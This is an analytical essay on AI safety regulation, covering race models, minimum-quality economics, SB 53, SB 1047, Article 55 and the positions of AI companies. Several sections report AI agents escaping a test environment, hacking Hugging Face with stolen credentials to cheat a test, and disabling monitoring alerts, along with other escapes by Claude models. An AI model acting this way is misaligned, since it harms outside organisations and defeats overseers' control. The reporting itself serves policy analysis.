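With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving enmity reduces the chance to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

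Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements to escape the race but do not model a legal minimum, which is easy to add. If two teams with full enmity must both keep their safety level s at 0.8 or above, both choose exactly 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 20%. Each team still has an even chance of winning because the rule lowers both scores by the same amount.

If the rule covers only one of the two teams, the other settles at about 0.69 and wins 61% of the time. The chance of disaster is then about 27%. A partial rule also helps in this model, since the unregulated team can stay ahead without cutting as many corners as before. But the regulated team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 39%, which is the disadvantage that supporters of a common standard object to.

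The result assumes that teams can trade safety for speed in only one way, and that the law controls it. If teams can gain speed by neglecting something the law doesn't measure, part of the risk returns. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, as in the last column of the earlier five-developer comparison.

The race model gives less support to laws that only spread information. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero when nobody knows anyone's capability, but 42% when everybody knows everyone's, because the leader can see how close its rival is and cuts safety accordingly. A law that made developers publish their capabilities but set no minimum level of safety could therefore make this race more dangerous.

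### When buyers cannot judge quality

Economists have a separate argument for minimum standards that doesn't depend on developers racing each other. Hayne Leland set it out in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), which considers markets where sellers know the quality of what they sell but buyers don't. Buyers will pay only a price that reflects average quality, which is too low for the best sellers. Those sellers leave, and average quality falls.

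A minimum standard can make trade possible for sellers who already meet it. Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, a seller of quality q will accept no less than q dollars, and buyers value that quality at 1.5 times q. At a price of $60, only sellers with quality up to 60 take part. Their average quality is 30, which is worth $45 to a buyer, so nobody buys. The same thing happens at every other price. If the law bans quality below 20, the sellers at $60 range from 20 to 60. Their average quality is 40, which is worth exactly $60 to a buyer, so they can trade.

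Leland found that a minimum standard is most likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality, demand responds little to price, better quality is cheap to provide, and buyers get little value from poor quality. He also expected that an industry that sets its own minimum would set it too high more often than too low, because keeping sellers out raises the price.

Leland's argument partly fits AI. Askell and colleagues compare AI models with aviation software, which customers cannot check for safety themselves. A minimum standard could help a hospital that wants a reliable model but can't tell which ones are reliable. The argument fits catastrophes less well, because most of the victims would not be customers. Even a perfectly informed buyer would pay little to protect strangers from an engineered pandemic. Harm to outsiders may justify a minimum standard in that case, but Leland's argument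 doesn't cover that harm.

His result also requires a regulator who can see the quality that buyers cannot, but Askell and colleagues doubt that even developers can measure the safety of their own systems well. And the minimum has to exclude the worst products. A law that lets each company choose its own level, like California's SB 53, may exclude none.

### Whether a minimum can also raise the best

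In the earlier five-developer example, much depended on whether careful companies relaxed to the legal minimum. Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) gives a reason they might improve instead. In his model, two firms choose the quality of their products and then compete on price. Higher quality requires a larger fixed investment but adds nothing to the cost of each unit. The firms choose very different levels of quality because similar products would force them into a price war. A minimum standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve, and the higher-quality firm then improves its own product to restore some of the gap.

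For example, suppose each buyer values quality q at t times q, with t spread evenly between 0 and 1 across buyers, and that q costs q²/2 to develop. Without a standard, the firms choose qualities of about 0.253 and 0.048. A minimum of 0.08 leads the better firm to raise its quality to about 0.260, and competition makes it cut its price by about 10%. A minimum of 0.1 is too strict, because the lower-quality firm can no longer cover its costs and leaves the market. The remaining firm then charges more than before for a quality of 0.25, slightly lower than it offered without a standard.

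Ronnen assumes that buyers can see quality and will pay for it, while Leland assumes that they can't see it, so the two results can't both support a standard for the same feature of the same product. Ronnen's assumption looks doubtful for protection against catastrophe. If customers don't reward a company for exceeding the minimum, it has no commercial reason to improve its safety when its rivals do, and Varian's prediction that every company stops at the standard is more likely to hold. Part of the cost of safety, such as monitoring what customers do with a model, also grows with use.

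Employees may give careful companies some of the reward that customers don't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose his company because of a responsible practice. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, a careful company has a reason to stay above the legal minimum, but his evidence is his own recruiting experience.

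### The developers who now ask for binding rules

Anthropic supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company favoured transparency laws at first because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and more detailed rules might have missed the important ones. He now wants rules closer to aviation regulation. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

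In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic committed on its own to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and Amodei asked governments to require this of its competitors. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying he is not waiting for legislation because passing laws takes time and AI advances quickly.

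Amodei's sequel outlines a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and controls on the overall pace of AI development. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets these measures as the least that Amodei would accept in a law. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate".

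OpenAI took longer to reach this position. On 9 September 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, the company asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds that the company wants mandatory evaluations of models before deployment.

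NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes the call as a reversal, since OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against. The company wants the rules to depend on a model's capabilities, not its developer's size. They would not restrict open models and would apply only to the handful of companies building the most powerful models, so "every developer" here means every developer at the frontier.

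In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane had already welcomed the three state laws as steps towards a common national standard, and OpenAI says it will keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts. However, Stan reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026) that OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC (a political spending group) that is trying to pre-empt state AI laws.

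Other company leaders have proposed new institutions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes an international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to get them to comply.

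The main legislators behind the three state laws doubt that these laws are enough. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they ask the labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing development, and say coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe.

The companies asking for binding rules would have to obey them, but they might also profit from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In the payoff table, both developers earn 8 under a rule that binds them both and 4 without it, so either would welcome the rule, whether it cared about the public or only about its own returns. A large company may also gain because it already has the lawyers and security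 staff that certification requires, while start-ups and open-source developers, as Axios notes, would find the process much harder.

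## Disclosure or required conduct: two views of what the standard should contain

Some supporters of a common standard favour disclosure duties, under which a company must publish or report what it does about safety but decides for itself how much to do. Others want conduct duties, which require every company to take certain precautions, such as testing its models or holding back a dangerous one. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which contained strong conduct duties, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

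### The case for disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group set out principles that it summed up as "trust but verify". In the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, presents the enlarged SB 53 as an application of the group's advice.

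Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach at greater length in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They begin with what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that an early law may entrench precautions that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. If a 2023 law had required companies to filter their chatbots' answers, for instance, it would have done little about today's AI agents, which can operate other computers by themselves.

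On their account, SB 53 eases the dilemma by producing evidence. The companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose their reasons. Officials check those claims, and legislators can later write better rules. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, had already called the act a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence.

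Disclosure laws also turn companies' safety promises into legal obligations. A company that ignores its own safety framework risks bad publicity, and since 2026 it has also risked a penalty in California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

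Singer, Ziosi and colleagues don't expect SB 53 to be enough for long. They want California to improve its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it learns of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of their report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and the law regulates both companies.

The earlier five-developer example illustrates how delaying a ceiling might increase risk. Suppose its invented risks are annual. The chance of a catastrophe within three years is 37.3% with no standard and 19.1% with a 2% ceiling on every developer from the start. If legislators instead spend two years collecting disclosures that change nobody's behaviour, and impose the ceiling only in the third year, the chance is 31.7%.

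An early rule might also require the wrong precautions. If it achieves nothing and stays in force for all three years, the chance remains 37.3%, so waiting would have been better. With these numbers, legislators should act at once if their rule has more than about a 31% chance of being right. But if they could replace a mistaken rule after two years, acting early would never be worse than waiting. The argument for waiting therefore depends heavily on how hard a bad law is to correct.

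### SB 1047 and the case for required conduct

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take safety measures before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and undergo annual audits. The bill also included prohibitions on deployment and a dedicated regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026).

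The shutdown duty was especially controversial. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics thought it technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development. A company that lets anyone download a model cannot later switch off every copy. Newsom's veto statement called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which is close to the argument for gathering evidence first. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry.

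SB 53 lost some provisions before becoming law. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the bill set no particular standards for safety plans. Developers only had to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. That version still provided for audits from 2030 and let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer. The committee's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), records that by September the legislature had dropped both provisions and raised the revenue threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. One change broadened the law by lowering the human toll that counts as a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths in the July version to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final act.

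Critics who prefer conduct duties object that a careless developer can satisfy SB 53 by publishing a careless policy. A company's framework could say that its chief executive decides case by case whether a model is too dangerous to release, that it consults outside experts when it sees fit, and that it protects unreleased models with ordinary office security. The company would have described its approach to each subject, and it could then release almost anything without violating its framework. The Attorney General might argue that such a thin document doesn't count as a framework, but the act sets no required level of safety to compare it with.

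The Stanford analysis makes the same complaint more generally, that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" where safety requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep even their voluntary promises. The state relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The group quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

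Wiener has moved closer to these critics. In February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast, he said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, though he thought audits might return under California's next governor. By September, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company, he believed Newsom should have accepted the original bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

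### What SB 53 makes a developer do

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, imposes both disclosure and conduct duties. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Writing and publishing it count as disclosure. The duties to implement and comply with it govern conduct, but the company decides what conduct the framework requires. The table applies the same distinction to the rest of the act.

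| Subject | What a large frontier developer must do | What it must publish or report |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Whatever its framework promises | How it defines and assesses its thresholds |
| Precautions against catastrophe | Whatever its framework promises | How it chooses them and reviews whether they are adequate |
| Security of unreleased weights | Whatever its framework promises | Its security practices |
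| Outside assessment | Whatever its framework promises | How it uses third parties, and how far they took part in assessing each new model |
| Release of a new model | Whatever its framework promises | A transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments |
| Models used inside the company | Whatever its framework promises | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, sent to the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Whatever its framework promises | A report to the state |
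| Changes to the framework | Review the framework every year | The new version and a justification, within 30 days of a material change |
| Employees who report dangers | Refrain from retaliation and run an anonymous reporting channel | A notice of their rights |

The rules on employees are the main exception to the pattern, because a company cannot set weaker ones for itself. They protect staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The company must give anyone who reports through the anonymous channel monthly updates on its investigation. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

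The state can punish a company that breaks its own framework, but not one that weakens the framework first. A company that had promised an outside test of every model could delete the promise and release its next model without one. The justification it publishes must not be materially misleading, but no one has to approve it. The text also doesn't make clear which version applies if the company releases a model after changing its framework but before publishing the change.

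Vague wording gives a company even more leeway. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group claimed that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that the company appeared not to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. If the Attorney General brought such a case, a court would have to decide what the company had promised before deciding whether it had broken that promise.

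Making promises enforceable can also discourage companies from promising much. Suppose one company promises an outside test before every release and another promises only to consider one. If both release a model without a test, only the first has broken the law. This is like the column in the earlier payoff table where the sanction applies to A alone, except that here A faces the sanction because it promised more.

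### Anthropic's pledge to pause and Article 55

The law does little to make a developer keep a safety promise, as a change of policy at Anthropic shows. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

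If such a pledge were part of a company's framework under SB 53, the company could be penalized for continuing without adequate safeguards, but it could lawfully remove the pledge first. If the pledge appeared only in a separate voluntary policy, the company would not even have to publish a justification for removing it.

Supporters of disclosure can answer that the change was at least visible. Outsiders could read the new policy and object to it, as the Future of Life Institute did. But disclosure did not reduce the competition that makes such a pledge hard to keep.

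The duties in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act apply whatever a company's own policy says. Suppose a company once protected its model weights against organised criminals and now protects them only against amateurs. Under SB 53 it can rewrite its framework to match, but under Article 55 the European Commission can find the new protection inadequate and penalise the company.

The Commission could not simply enforce Anthropic's old pledge, because Article 55 names no level of danger at which a provider must stop development. It would have to show that particular precautions were not "adequate", a vague word whose meaning a company can dispute, just as OpenAI disputed the meaning of its own framework. But the regulator, and ultimately a court, can require more than the company has offered.

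### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents in what it took to be an isolated environment. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. KQED reports more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test.

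Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

At a state legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local also quotes this testimony. The definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, and most of them clearly exclude the attack.

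OpenAI lost control of its models, but the act counts a loss of control only when it causes "death or bodily injury", and nobody has reported either. The same condition applies to unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. The act also counts harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. An unsupervised cyberattack can qualify as such a risk, but the reported effects of this one were far below the act's thresholds for deaths, injuries or property damage.

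The fourth part of the definition covers models that deceive their developer, and it doesn't require an injury. Its exception for tests designed to elicit deception may not apply, because OpenAI was testing cybersecurity skills. It is harder to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, not just escaped from the test environment, and that they did so in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". An official could plausibly argue that agents meet the second condition if they escape control and attack another company. Whether they meet the first depends on what they did to hide their activity. Snow's conclusion about this part is therefore open to argument.

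The definition fits poorly with the case for disclosure. If the aim is to learn about dangers before they cause a catastrophe, near misses are among the most useful events to report, and a system that requires reports mostly after deaths and injuries will miss them. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had also escaped from test environments and entered three outside organisations. The public learned of these events mainly because the companies chose to announce them or because a victim noticed. Under SB 53, a developer could probably keep quiet about a similar escape legally.

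It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The ability to shut down a model helps only if someone notices in time that it has escaped. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the escape before the attack. Safety measures before training, or an audit of the company's test environments, might have helped more.

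Bonta made the allegation in a lawsuit he filed on 16 November. According to CBS News, he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both claims rest on general laws that also apply to other industries. He wants the court to order OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments, and he seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The Associated Press adds that he wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he describes. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had found. If Bonta wins, general law will have imposed the kind of conduct duty that SB 53 lacks, though only on one company and after the incident.

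### OpenAI's request to change the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the act, which it had once opposed. In the request, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI says it wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

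Both proposals are duties of conduct, so OpenAI, which had welcomed SB 53 as a foundation, was now asking for more than disclosure. But it defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could both bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. An agent that got into a hospital's network and disabled equipment without touching confidential data might not count. An agent that took over its own developer's servers would not count either.

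California had not amended SB 53 by 2 December 2026. Newsom responded first with an executive order on 18 September, which gave a group of experts two months to recommend changes to the law. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), he asked them to consider, among other proposals, an emergency shutdown mechanism for frontier models and a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover a loss of control like the one at OpenAI. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

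The resulting report moved much further towards required conduct. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its main recommendations. The state, rather than each company, would set the minimum standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies, was on the expert panel.

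CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate in advance that they could shut those systems down.

As evidence accumulated, California moved from disclosure towards required conduct, which is what supporters of disclosure had said it should do. But the most important evidence was an attack that SB 53 had not required anyone to report.

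Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom wanted legislators to pass the new measures within 30 days, before he left office. The legislative session ended on 30 November, and every pending bill expired. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), the legislative expert Chris Micheli said the new legislature would meet briefly on 7 December and then recess until 4 January. He thought a special session before then was unlikely.

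CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that Newsom planned another executive order to let state agencies prepare for them. Such an order can speed up preparations but cannot change the statute's definition of an incident. Whether to change it is now up to the new legislature and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on standards, incident reporting and shutdown powers.

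### A developer that does not care about its reputation

Most disclosure duties rely on how people react to what a company publishes. Customers may leave, good researchers may refuse to join, and investors may worry about lawsuits. A developer that doesn't mind these reactions can publish a permissive framework and carry on as before.

Disclosure can still affect such a developer in other ways. Its employees can report dangers without losing their jobs, false statements about its safety work can lead to a penalty, and what it publishes can become evidence against it. The Associated Press notes that Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. OpenAI may have disclosed more than it had to. A company that cares only about avoiding legal trouble would see the lawsuit as a reason to publish no more than the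 law requires, so the exact wording of disclosure duties matters most for the companies least willing to disclose.

Whether a conduct duty works depends on the penalty for breaking it, not on anyone's opinion of the company. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $600 million would lose $5 million by delaying a model for a safety test. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation would not be enough to make it wait, even if punishment were certain. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $18 million, which is enough if the developer thinks it has more than about a 28% chance of having to pay. If California turned every disclosure duty in SB 53 into a conduct duty but left the penalties unchanged, it could still fail to change this developer's behaviour.

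A company would find it harder to treat a shutdown order than a fine as a business expense, because it could not pay to keep the model running. The proposed shutdown power is therefore the measure best suited to a developer that is indifferent to criticism and moderate fines. But officials can use it to limit the damage only once they know that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's agents carried out thousands of actions against Hugging Face within hours, so a report 48 hours later would have come too late to stop them.

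## The case that minimum standards miss the target or do harm

Supporters of disclosure duties and of conduct duties both want a legal minimum, though they disagree about what it should require. Critics doubt that a minimum would help. Some think it would fail to restrain the least careful developer. Others expect it to do harm by protecting large companies from competition, giving careful developers a reason to do less, or writing today's poor practice into law.

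### The dangerous developer may be out of reach

If the least careful developer works where the law doesn't apply, a minimum standard slows only companies that were already fairly careful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and now chair of his council of science advisers, made a version of this argument in a September 2026 post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He said they did not need evaluators "to police competitors who aren't even at the frontier", and that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he had predicted a month earlier that China would win if the US government tested and approved models before release.

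The objection is most serious if the outcome depends only on the first developer to build a powerful system. In the earlier five-developer example, if each developer has a 20% chance of being first, the total risk is 3.0%. Suppose a law slows four of them, and the fifth, working abroad, now has a 30% chance. If the four are no more careful than before, the total risk rises to 3.9%. Even if the law made those four perfectly safe, the total would still be 3.0%.

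A law that requires companies to publish a safety framework would slow them little, but some of Amodei's proposals would slow them more. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If a foreign rival were also about four months behind and did not pause, it would close half to three quarters of the gap during the wait.

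Amodei agrees that one company that doesn't comply could endanger the public, but he concludes that the law should require every frontier company to comply. He would combine the law with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres, so that foreign rivals could not easily use the delay to catch up.

Sacks's own description of the industry also weakens the objection. If two American companies dominate the frontier, American law can reach much of the present ability to cause a catastrophe. The companies could slow down voluntarily, as he suggests, and Anthropic did postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. But according to Diario TI, Amodei presents such steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and a rival that doesn't slow down gains from each one.

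### Fixed costs and large incumbents

An audit may cost a start-up nearly as much as it costs a large company, but the start-up has far less revenue to pay for it. Townhall argues that large companies absorb such costs easily, whereas legal liability grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic more. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to turn regulation to its own advantage through a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

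A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) consider a dominant firm that competes with many small ones. When the small firms' costs go up, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its average cost does. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business, or sell at a loss first as it would in a price war. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

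Their condition for the strategy to pay is

ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)ε_s))

where ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities ε and ε_s measure how strongly customers' demand and the small firms' supply respond to price. With a market share of 60%, a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 2, the right-hand side is 0.44. A rule that adds $1 to the small firms' cost per unit is then profitable for the dominant firm if it adds less than 44 cents to its own. If customers were three times as sensitive to price, the limit would be 21 cents.

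The American state laws do not fit this theory well. California exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of the duties, so the law adds little to their costs, while their largest competitors bear the full cost. Amodei also wants his proposed federal law to apply only to frontier companies.

If the extra duties cost $5 million a year, they take 1% of revenue from a company that has just grown past $500 million, but only 0.01% from a competitor that earns $50 billion. Most of this is a fixed cost, which doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer and so isn't part of the formula above. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, and they work out when raising rivals' fixed costs is profitable too. Higher fixed costs can help a dominant firm by driving rivals out of the market or keeping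 them from entering. A cost of 1% of revenue seems unlikely to do that, but a duty to delay each model for months of testing might.

The objection is stronger in Europe, where a small company whose model crosses the 10^25 threshold has the same safety duties as Google. It would also be stronger in the United States if Congress followed OpenAI's advice to base the rules on a model's capabilities instead of its developer's size. But the exemption for small companies leaves a small developer with a dangerous model outside most of the law.

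Trump makes a related objection in his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), that fifty sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, also thinks inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most.

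The administration still opposed a Utah bill that mostly exempted small companies, using much the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the senate. Given the exemption, concern for start-ups can hardly have been the main reason for the White House's opposition.

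### Relaxation and false reassurance

If careful developers relax to the legal minimum, the public can end up at greater risk than with no law, as in the five-developer example. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that something similar can happen within a supply chain. In its model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. Both can make the system safer, and they share revenue that grows with the safety of the finished product.

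A minimum safety standard can make a product less safe if it binds only one of the companies that build it. Suppose two companies build a product together and split the revenue equally. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 4 units of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a law, each adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety of 2 and each company makes a profit of 3. Now suppose the law requires a safety of at least 1.6 and makes only the second company responsible for meeting it. The first can stop investing, because the second must reach 1.6 anyway. The first company's profit rises to 3.2, the second's falls to 0.64, and the product's safety falls to 1.6.

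The first company can't do this if it must meet its own safety minimum. With a minimum of 1.1 for the first company's work and 2.2 for the finished product, safety rises to 2.2 and each company's profit rises to 3.19. Neither company would have put in that much effort voluntarily, because each pays for all of its own effort but receives only half of the extra revenue.

The result is mainly an argument against regulating only the businesses that use AI, but the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to the companies that train the models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) also finds no such backfiring in a model with several competing downstream businesses and a different formula for the cost of accidents. In that model, a minimum standard for either the developer or the downstream businesses increases investment in safety, although a strict one cuts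 profits and might push the AI developer out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. The main model in each paper has only one general-purpose developer, so neither paper can show whether competing frontier companies would reduce their safety efforts to a legal minimum.

A minimum standard can also mislead people about developers who don't relax their precautions. A hospital might take a clean audit as proof that a model is safe, when the auditor checked only whether the company had followed its own framework. If Mowshowitz is right that even Anthropic's best practice is inadequate, every company could pass its audit and still be dangerous. Sacks also doubts the auditors, claiming that METR, a research group that Amodei suggested as an outside evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

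Minimum standards could do more harm if complying with them also protected a company in court. Sacks accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Townhall complained in September that Amodei had not mentioned liability. Amodei answered in his November essay that regulation should not exempt companies from liability. California's SB 813 takes a middle course by counting an audit only as evidence.

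### Rules that come too early

Meta objected that the EU's Code of Practice created legal uncertainty and included measures beyond the scope of the AI Act. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* also quotes Meta's Joel Kaplan as saying that this over-reach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and stunt European companies that wanted to build on them. Some of those companies had raised the same concern.

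The complaint about scope is a coherent reason not to sign, since a company can comply with the act in other ways. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to reconcile with refusing, because without the code Meta has to persuade the European Commission that its own methods are adequate. Kroet notes that companies that don't sign can also expect more inspections. Refusing the code also doesn't remove the costs of the act itself. Kaplan's quoted statement doesn't identify a measure that would delay a particular model, so his prediction about Europe is hard to test.

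Trump wrote that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us", according to ASIS's *Trump Signs AI EO*. In his executive order he also claims that state laws force "ideological bias" into models and sometimes regulate beyond the state's borders. His example of bias is a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. The point about borders does apply to laws on frontier models. A developer can't easily train a safer model for Californians alone, so California's rules can affect everybody. Trump also told officials to look for laws that violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to disclose information. That argument could threaten disclosure duties in particular.

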